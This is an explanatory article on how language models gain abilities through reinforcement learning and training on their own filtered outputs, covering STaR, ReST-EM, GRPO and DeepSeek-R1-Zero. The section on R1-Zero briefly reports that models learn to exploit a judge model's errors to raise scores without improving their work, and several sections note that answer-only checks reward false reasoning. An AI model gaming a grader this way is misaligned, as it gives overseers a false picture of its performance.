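# Abilities AI models learn from reinforcement learning and their own output, without source documents

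## What a list of training sources can tell us, and where it stops

A large language model is a program that continues text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers shape those probabilities by training the model in several stages, each with different text. Much of that text comes from web pages, books and code written by people. But some abilities of current models come from a stage in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. To learn what a model can do from its training documents, a reader needs to know which stages have them.

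### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal as maximising the sum of the logarithm of that probability over all positions in the text. The correct token is always in the passage, so nobody has to label it. The result is the base model. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge.

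The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a model's pretraining data. The text totals 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 40% is web pages, 35% is code, and nearly all the rest is science and mathematics. Removing exact copies cut the web pages from 245 billion to 97 billion. People wrote most text of this kind for reasons unrelated to training a model, but some pretraining text is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. The corpus behind *K2-Horizon* includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

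Many developers then add mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective body of text. Reflection's team started from research papers, licensed textbooks, code repositories and forum threads with accepted answers, and had several open models rewrite them as tutorials and problems. They might take a derivation from a paper, pose it as a self-contained task and withhold the result. A model wrote the final text, but it is based on a human document that the developer could name.

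Fine-tuning on examples trains the model on requests paired with good responses. These examples already include text from both people and models. Van Duijn and colleagues list WildChat, over a million exchanges between real users and ChatGPT, and OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning chains that stronger models wrote. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. For Beam, an earlier version of the same model wrote the examples, and the team kept the ones that passed checks for correctness and quality.

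Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own scored attempts at tasks, without target text. For each task, the model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt, and an update shifts the model towards attempts that scored well. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In RL on verifiable rewards, it comes from a verifier, a program such as an answer matcher or a set of unit tests. The tasks, tools, rules and verifier together make up the environment.

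So at this stage people write the task and the check. Reflection collected several million tasks from open repositories, vendors and its own generators, then kept nearly one million of the hardest. The model wrote everything else, more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. A software task typically included a problem statement, a working copy of a code repository, a verifier and a reference solution. Reflection therefore had a document stating the answer, but it tried to keep the answer from the model by stripping later commits out of the repository.

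The order of the later stages varies. The largest K2-Horizon model had its last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations after RL.

### Three kinds of inventory and the assumption they share

A source-based inventory describes what a model knows or can do by listing, searching or filtering its training documents.

The simplest kind of source list names datasets. *K2-Horizon* has a table of five pretraining collections with their contents and sizes, including 5.29 terabytes of web and question-answering text and 8.37 terabytes under the heading of reasoning, planning, games and rewrites. The release also includes code that can regenerate the data for the later stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) names a dataset for every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, including reinforcement learning. The European Union's template for public training summaries calls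 for a much coarser list. A list of datasets gives the subject matter and origin of the text, but readers have to guess what a model would learn from it.

A search index allows a closer look at the training text. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one over the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an earlier Olmo model. It finds long, unusual stretches of the model's response that also occur word for word in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them, in under five seconds on average. When the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the index found one line of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in a dataset from the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues warn against reading such a match as the cause of the output. A failed search also needs careful interpretation, because a word-for-word search misses documents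 that make the same claim in other words. *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it by breaking a passage into separate claims and searching for each. An index can also cover only part of the training data. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the Swiss model Apertus.

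Liu and colleagues include the datasets for reinforcement learning in their index. Ettinger and colleagues describe their dataset as a collection of challenging prompts, and say their open release lets people trace a model's reasoning back to its training data. But a search of that collection can trace what the model learned from its own rollouts only as far back as the prompts, unless someone saved the rollouts and indexed them too.

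Researchers can go beyond listing training sources by filtering out the documents on a topic, training a model from scratch, and checking what it cannot do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text related to biological threats. A keyword list let through over 90% of documents. One version of the pipeline used a small classifier to judge the rest, while a stricter version removed everything the list had flagged. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did poorly on questions about the removed material and showed no loss elsewhere. They remained resistant to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text token by token. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with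 about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

The best evidence for the inventories is that models lose abilities when documents are removed from their training data. The inventories all assume that whatever a model can do is somewhere in its training documents. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues open their paper by stating that training data determines a model's performance. Rathi and Radford write that capabilities "directly distill their training corpora" and that the stages after pretraining only draw them out.

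The assumption holds up well for facts, and both filtering experiments mostly tested knowledge of facts. A virus's mutations have to be written down somewhere before a model can report them, unless someone puts them in the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information supplied that way. But the source of a model's knowledge can be easy to overlook. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, had learned some basic French, apparently from scattered phrases that English writers had quoted, so no list of its datasets would have had an entry for French.

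Skills are harder to trace to a training source. During reinforcement learning, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run had included any search or browsing tasks. The short fine-tuning stage beforehand had covered web search, so a complete list of training sources would have given some hint of the ability. But readers could not have predicted from the list that practice on other tasks would improve it.

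### What "no source document" can mean

Skills described as having no source document fall into three different situations, and one experiment includes all three. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language of rewriting rules. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model saw a long word and had to reduce it to a single symbol within 256 tokens. It scored 1 if its steps had the right format and the last symbol was correct, and 0 otherwise. Nothing checked whether the steps in between were correct. The longer problems did not fit into 256 tokens if the model applied one rule at a time, and during training it began to rewrite "bae" as "a" in a single step. The paper compares this to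 algebra, where a practised student simplifies 3(x + 2) − 3x to 6 without expanding the bracket.

In the strictest sense, "no source document" means that the text did not exist before the model produced it, which is true here. The generator behind the pretraining text wrote only single-rule steps, so the merged step was nowhere in that text. The researchers know this because they built the generator. Almost nobody can make this claim about a model trained on trillions of tokens from the web, because a failed search might only mean that the skill appears in other words, in a part of the corpus outside the index, or in fragments like GPT-2's French.

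A weaker claim is that text showing the shortcut existed only as the model's own output during training. At some point a rollout contained the merged step, ended on the right symbol and scored 1, and the model learned from it. But the model had to write that rollout first, so the text cannot explain where the shortcut came from. The text is also lost unless the developer saves rollouts.

The third situation concerns what the researchers supplied, which was the starting words, the correct final symbols, the format check and the limit of 256 tokens. All of this is on record and anyone could search it, but none of it describes a shortcut. The training program uses the correct symbols to check whether an attempt succeeded, and the token limit makes long solutions fail. Human input shaped the skill quite strongly without describing it, so it would be wrong to say that the model learned "without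 human data".

### Measuring what the base model could already do

That the shortcut was missing from the pretraining text does not settle whether it was missing from the base model. A base model gives some probability to a huge number of continuations that it never met in training, and the merged step may have been one of them, rare but available. Researchers test for this by sampling many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The measure is pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, define it as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

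pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15%, and with 256 it is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A user who asks once and a researcher who draws 256 samples would therefore probably reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can solve the problem.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. For a whole test, researchers compute pass@k for each problem and average the results, which gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k. Putting the test's average success rate into the formula instead can give a result that is far off. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves the first half the time and the second never. The average success rate is 25%, and with k = 16 the formula gives 99%. The true figure is about 50%, because the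 model will almost certainly solve the first problem at least once in 16 tries but will never solve the second.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite batch of samples. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. The fraction is the proportion of those picks that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in four samples, half of all pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the simpler formula gives 44%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms by simulation that the simpler formula gives biased estimates when used this way, and credits the standard estimate to Chen and colleagues (2021).

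Abdulsalam and colleagues applied the measure to their base model on 80 problems whose step-by-step solutions were at or beyond the token limit. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. Its failure on those 32 is strong evidence that it had no practical access to their solutions, but doesn't prove that the success rate p is zero. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand would still go unsolved in 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time. High values can also mislead, because a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses.

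Researchers disagree about what such measurements show. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a split between studies that find training after pretraining mainly draws out abilities the base model already had, and studies that find it produces new kinds of behaviour. If the first group is right, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, so an answer that the base model gave once in a hundred attempts might become the usual one. The documents would then still account for the skill, however well hidden it was. If the second group is right, at least some of the time, a model can join simple skills into a procedure that it could not carry out before, and even a complete, perfectly searchable list of everything it read would not contain that procedure. For any given skill, the evidence therefore has to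 show whether the base model could already do it, at a rate that enough sampling would reveal, or whether training on the model's own attempts produced it.

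## Training a model on its own filtered answers

The simplest way to train a model on its own attempts is rejection sampling. The model answers a set of questions, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest as though a person had written them. Bootstrapped reasoning repeats this process with the improved model, whose correct answers become the next training set. The best-known early version is the "Self-Taught Reasoner", which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022).

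### The STaR loop

Language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2022 there were plenty of datasets with questions and final answers, but written reasoning was scarce and expensive to collect. Zelikman and colleagues therefore started with ordinary question sets, a handful of worked examples (ten for one of the tests) and GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

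1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. Where the model failed, it sees the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes reasoning that leads there. If it ends on the right answer, the program stores the reasoning without the hint.
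4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the new model starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five choices per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the bare answers. STaR raised its score to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. Without the hints, STaR reached 68.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, STaR scored only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on the bare answers, and the hints hardly helped.

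Addition shows most clearly how each round of training builds on the last. GPT-J at first got under 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round with hints it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. But in the first round the model must solve some problems by more than luck. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, never began to improve, even on arithmetic.

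### Drawing more samples

STaR drew one unaided answer per question in each round, whereas Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 per question in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled new solutions and removed those with wrong answers or faulty calculations. From the rest they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. One round of fine-tuning on these and the human solutions together raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%.

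That model wrote about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five were distinct. Keeping the duplicates made little difference, so the number of different solutions seems to matter more than the total. Pooling samples from several models, which is partly distillation, raised the score to 49.3%.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to training in repeated rounds, with the ReST-EM method and much larger models, from Google's PaLM 2 family. They drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem to stop easy problems from dominating. As in STaR, they started each round's fine-tuning from the base model.

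The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, an older statistical method for problems in which something important is hidden. Here the hidden thing is which solution the model ought to write. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to question x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if not. The goal is to raise the total probability of accepted solutions. Nobody can add that up over every possible text, so the method alternates between two steps:

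- **Expectation:** form a target distribution q(y|x) proportional to r(x, y) · p(y|x).
- **Maximisation:** adjust the model to maximise the sum of q(y|x) · log p(y|x) over the solutions.

Suppose a model writes correct solution A 6% of the time, correct solution B 2% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. The target distribution includes only the correct solutions, with A at 75% and B at 25%. In practice no one calculates these figures, because sampling many solutions and deleting the wrong ones leaves A and B in roughly those proportions. The maximisation step is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining solutions. Standard reinforcement learning has the same goal but keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, whereas ReST-EM collects a whole batch before updating the model.

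The expectation step multiplies the model's own probabilities by 0 or 1, so filtering cannot give any probability to a solution that had none at the start of the round. Anything new has to come from the fine-tuning. All questions share the same parameters, so a change that favours good solutions to some questions can make better solutions to others more likely, and the next round can then sample those. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. Three rounds took the larger PaLM 2 model to 41.9% on MATH, while one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. The difference is small, and they could not afford to repeat such runs to measure the noise.

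In all, that model gained 6.34 percentage points on MATH. On the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the results worse, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

### What people supply and what the model writes

As in reinforcement learning, people supply the questions and the means of checking the answers. They also write a few worked examples to show the model what a solution looks like. In STaR and ReST-EM, the model writes all the solutions it is trained on.

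Model-written solutions can be better training text than human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions that a model had solved at least once, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each question and another copy on a model-written solution to each. The second copy did better. The researchers suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

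### Where the loop breaks

A check on the final answer also lets lucky guesses into the training set. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives a simple example. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. Asked how many hours of reading remain, the model subtracted 90 from 60 and concluded that Jo had read −30 pages. It then divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 and got the correct answer, 4.

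Hints can make this worse, because a model that already has the answer can attach any argument to it. In one STaR experiment, GPT-J was asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then chose "train station", the answer marked correct. Singh and colleagues tried hints, found that they produced many more solutions of this kind, and relied on varied sampling instead. Zelikman and colleagues had rejected varied sampling for the same reason, so neither way of getting more correct answers is safe with a check this weak.

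Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, measured the damage on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A program recomputed the arithmetic in each solution, looked for numbers that contradicted earlier ones, and rejected impossible values such as negative counts of people. About 34% of the solutions with correct answers failed. Zhang then ran five rounds of training with different filters:

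| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Final answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Answer and steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

After one round the answer-only filter was slightly ahead, so a short experiment would not have shown the problem. The step check is crude because it passes any arithmetic the program cannot parse. These results also come from one model trained on one dataset. Stronger models also reach right answers by false reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found this at rates from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini, but on 32 questions chosen because another model had reached right answers to them by false reasoning.

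Questions that the model never solves produce no training text. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, these were about a third of the MATH questions. *HexIt* (2026) ran a similar loop on a geometry task, cutting solid shapes into six-sided blocks, and the model solved fewer new shapes each round. Extra training on the old solutions did not improve results on validation shapes, so progress depended on finding new solutions.

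STaR's hints were an early answer to this problem. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more gradual version for reinforcement learning, in which the model sees part of a solution sketch on hard problems and less of it as it improves. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) starts from the model's failed attempts and corrects them over several rounds. It tested this on 197 problems on which a model had stopped improving, none of which the model solved in 64 fresh attempts each. With the same number of guided continuations, the model reached verified solutions to 147. A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may therefore still be close to a solution, although the guidance may have supplied some of what it lacked.

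Repeated rounds can also make a model's answers more alike. Fine-tuning makes the kinds of answers that succeeded more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that variety fell steadily under three methods of repeated training, in wrong answers as well as right ones. The loss of variety matters because the next round relies on the occasional unusual attempt that works. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues tested wrote almost 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than three of them were distinct, and rejection sampling didn't improve the model.

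How much variety a model loses depends on the filter. *Mind the Gap* (2024) compared filtering by the true answers with filtering by a larger model's judgement. Over the rounds, pass@k at large k held up with true answers but fell with the larger model as judge, because on some questions the model being trained converged on a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that rejection sampling increased variety in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while a common reinforcement learning method reduced it. But after rejection sampling, the share of hard problems the model solved at small k was 3 to 3.5 percentage points lower than before training. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that pass@k rose at every k they tried. The two experiments differ in almost every respect. For example, Singh and colleagues kept up to ten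 solutions per problem, while Rath and colleagues kept only the shortest correct one.

### Building answers to harder problems from easier ones

Except for the unfiltered run, all of these methods need a way to check each answer, and they get no training text from problems that are too hard for the model. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome both limits. The model solves the easy parts of a hard problem, and a rule joins the partial answers into a training target for the whole problem. The method does not check this target against the true answer. After training on many such targets, the model attempts the whole problem in one go, and its answers go into the next round.

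They tested this on three tasks with small models of 14.2 million parameters, each of which had seen only small problems:

- **Grid routes.** The model writes the moves from a start to a goal through a chain of rooms. The rule joins the routes for single rooms with the moves along the corridors between them.
- **Addition.** The rule splits 1133 + 2244 into 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, then writes the two sums side by side as 3377.
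- **Longest run.** The model names the symbol with the longest unbroken run in a string, and the length of that run. The rule cuts the string in two and takes the longer of the two runs.

For comparison, other copies of the models trained on their own direct answers to the same large problems. The accuracies below are averages over the sizes beyond the starting range:

| Task | Starting range | Extended to | Joined targets | Direct answers as targets |
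|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | 1 room | 13 rooms | 80.9% | 0% |
| Addition | 3–7 digits | 23 digits | 93.7% | 0% |
| Longest run | 6–10 symbols | 83 symbols | 97.6% | 75.9% |

Accuracy was lower on the largest problems, at 47% for 13 rooms and 80% for 23 digits. The longest-run result is less impressive than it looks because the starting model already scored 59.8% on the longer strings.

The method failed in three ways. First, errors in the parts carried over into the training targets built from them. Shin and colleagues ran the grid task from starting models of different quality. A model that solved 79.9% of single rooms at the start finished at 19.4% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 99.4% finished at 80.9%. The gap grew from about 20 points to more than 60 because one wrong room makes a whole target wrong. The weaker model got about 21.4% of the rooms in its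 first training chains wrong. If errors in two rooms are independent, 1 − 0.786², or about 38%, of its two-room targets should be wrong. The measured figure was 38.1%, compared with 1.2% for the stronger model. By the last round, 77.1% of the weaker model's 13-room targets were wrong, compared with 4.7% of the stronger model's.

The rule itself can also give wrong answers because it doesn't carry digits from one block to the next. To add 1160 and 2245, it joins 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 into 33105 instead of 3405. With such wrong answers in the training set, average accuracy on the longer sums ended at 33.5%. The 93.7% in the table was reached with a filter that discarded every problem with a carry between blocks.

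The third failure is harder to spot because every target can be correct. In the string 0111111200, the longest run is six 1s, but it crosses the middle. The halves, 01111 and 11200, have runs of only four and two, so the rule answers four. A filter can remove such strings, but then the training data has no string whose longest run is longer than the runs in its halves. The trained model's accuracy fell almost to zero on runs that crossed the middle and were three symbols longer than any run in either half. Its overall score was still 97.6% because such strings are rare.

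Shin and colleagues combine the first two failures in one inequality. Let ε be the share of targets with at least one wrong part, and ξ the share that the rule would get wrong even with correct parts. The share of wrong targets is then at most ε + ξ. Joined targets can be useful even when many are wrong, because they are more accurate than the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is below the model's error rate on whole problems.

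They also helped on more realistic tasks. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 119 single text-processing commands, then trained on pipelines that joined two to four of them. It reached 83% to 94% accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands, while a model trained on direct answers never exceeded 11%. Accuracy again depended on coverage, averaging 88% when every command in a pipeline had appeared in the joined training examples and 46% when none had, even though the model still practised every command singly.

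In another experiment, the model had to apply five string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct attempt, and its accuracy stayed at 0%. A short round of training on joined targets, 77% of which were correct, gave the model enough successes to learn from. Its accuracy then reached 19.2% with half as much generated text.

It is less clear how much of this ability was new. Shin and colleagues also gave the starting models the decomposition and used the rule to join their answers, without further training. This scored 88.6% on grids, compared with 80.9% for the trained model, and 94.9% on commands, compared with 88.1%. In those tasks, training mostly taught the model to do in one pass what it could already do in pieces. On the longer sums, however, the trained model got 93.7% right, while the starting model with the rule got 23.2%, almost exactly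 the sums with no carry between blocks. The trained model had apparently learned carrying from sums within blocks and applied it at positions where the rule failed.

### What a document list would show

A list of human-written sources for GPT-J after STaR would leave out the reasoning that the model wrote and then trained on. A list for a model trained with ReST-EM could mislead readers, because MATH comes with human solutions. Readers who saw MATH listed would probably assume that the model had learned from those solutions, but it had learned from its own.

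A developer could fix this fairly easily, because each round of rejection sampling produces an ordinary dataset. One round of ReST-EM on MATH produces at most ten solutions to each of 7,500 questions, or 75,000 short texts. To be useful as a source record, each entry would also need to include the version of the model that wrote it and the filter that accepted it.

A saved dataset would still not reliably show what the model can do. A reader who knew the joining rule and saw Shin and colleagues' addition data might expect the model to fail whenever a carry crosses between blocks, but it usually succeeds. The longest-run data has correct targets for strings of up to 83 symbols, so the same reader would expect the model to handle any string of that length. Only a test on strings with unusually long runs would show that it can't handle them all.

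## Reinforcement learning with an automatic check

Rejection sampling trains a model only on its successful attempts. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the failed attempts, by making them less likely. The best-known account of RLVR is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1.

### One training step

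DeepSeek used an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, a training step works like this:

1. The model reads the question, for example a competition problem with a numerical answer.
2. It writes a group of G separate rollouts. DeepSeek set G to 16.
3. A verifier scores each rollout, say 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how well the rollout did compared with the rest of its group.
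5. An optimiser changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely.

If r₁ to r_G are the scores, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Correct rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. With only one correct rollout out of eight, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one.

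Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only over many rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

The optimiser also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ_i be the probability of rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The optimiser maximises the group's average of

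min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D

The clip function replaces any ρ_i outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, making a correct rollout more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't increase the total any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over a whole run.

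An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second network of similar size to predict how well a rollout will score. GRPO avoids the need for this network by using the group's average score as the prediction.

The drawback of this saving is that a group provides no signal for favouring one rollout over another when all its rollouts get the same score. If all eight rollouts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean, so every r_i minus the mean is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so programs add a tiny number to it or skip the group.) The differences are also 0 if every rollout succeeds. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a sampler that filters out both kinds of group so that they don't take up space in the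 training batch.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Its researchers skipped fine-tuning on examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would narrow what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The score was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. The researchers gave the model no worked solutions during this stage, and the score did not depend on how the model reasoned.

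The researchers used only rules to compute the score. They did not use a second model as judge because they had seen models learn to exploit a judge's errors over long training, which raises the score without improving the work.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million rollouts. It cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

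Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain much of this. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, though *DeepSeek-R1* notes that reworded copies could get through. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on problems from the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which are newer than the base model's training text.

During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest a writer is reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one answer, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and began again from the first line.

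DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed because it had the right incentive. The researchers did not instruct the model to double-check its work or reward it specifically for doing so. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The model's use of "wait" began to surge at about the same time, so the higher limit may account for some of the change.

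### Self-checking in the base model

DeepSeek's word counts begin at the start of reinforcement learning, so they cannot show where the self-checking came from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions using R1-Zero's template. To count self-checking, they combined a search for phrases such as "check again" with another model's judgement, because either method alone made obvious mistakes. Even before reinforcement learning, the base model produced a fair number of these passages. On a question about Pascal's triangle, for example, it wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. R1-Zero checked itself more often.

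*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces models' use of the word "wait" to training before reinforcement learning. It compares versions of one base model from different points in pretraining and mid-training, then tracks reinforcement learning from base models that use the word and from ones that don't. It treats one well-known report of "wait a moment" emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. Some researchers report self-verification emerging in models with around a trillion parameters, but the paper points out that they did not measure how often the base model already did this.

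The base model's pretraining text is a likely source of R1-Zero's reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text was ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added. But it contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions, its pretraining had included some. A list of datasets with the entry "web pages" would not show that another company's models had written some of the reasoning.

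R1-Zero's answers were not reliably more accurate when it checked itself. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which the model sometimes checked itself, and compared the responses that included self-checking with the rest. On nearly half of the questions, the self-checking responses were no more accurate. Self-checking might still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, but this comparison could not test that.

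Some of the growth in length may be a side effect of the algorithm. In its original form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, the push against each token is ten times weaker in the longer one. Training therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, a small Qwen model's wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not include the division by length, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth in length this explains.

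The same experiments show how much a measured gain depends on the starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question and 7.9% when the question was placed in R1-Zero's template. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions raised the average to around 40% from either start, a gain of about 7 points without the template and 32 with it. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek's own base model, because the template made that model more likely to answer the question.

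Pretraining also affected how much models gained from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, and its average score rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. They then gave the base model extra pretraining on mathematical web text and on questions joined to their solutions. This model scored close to zero with the template before reinforcement learning and 20.7% after it. The added documents clearly mattered, although they appeared to have made the model worse when it was tested just before reinforcement learning. How far such results generalise is part of a wider dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities or makes existing ones more dependable.

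### From mathematics problems to software and tools

R1-Zero answered self-contained questions. DeepSeek had used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took so long, and R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek also left out mathematical proofs, since a program that compares final answers cannot check them. A formal proof checker can, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The developer has to supply a statement to prove but no reference proof.

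*MiMo-V2.6* shows how much larger training runs had become by October 2026. The models train in software environments where they can run commands and see the results, on tasks in programming, general office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Each training step uses about 25,000 rollouts (16 for each of 1,568 prompts), compared with 512 for R1-Zero. Rollouts average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% over a run that cost $2.6 million.

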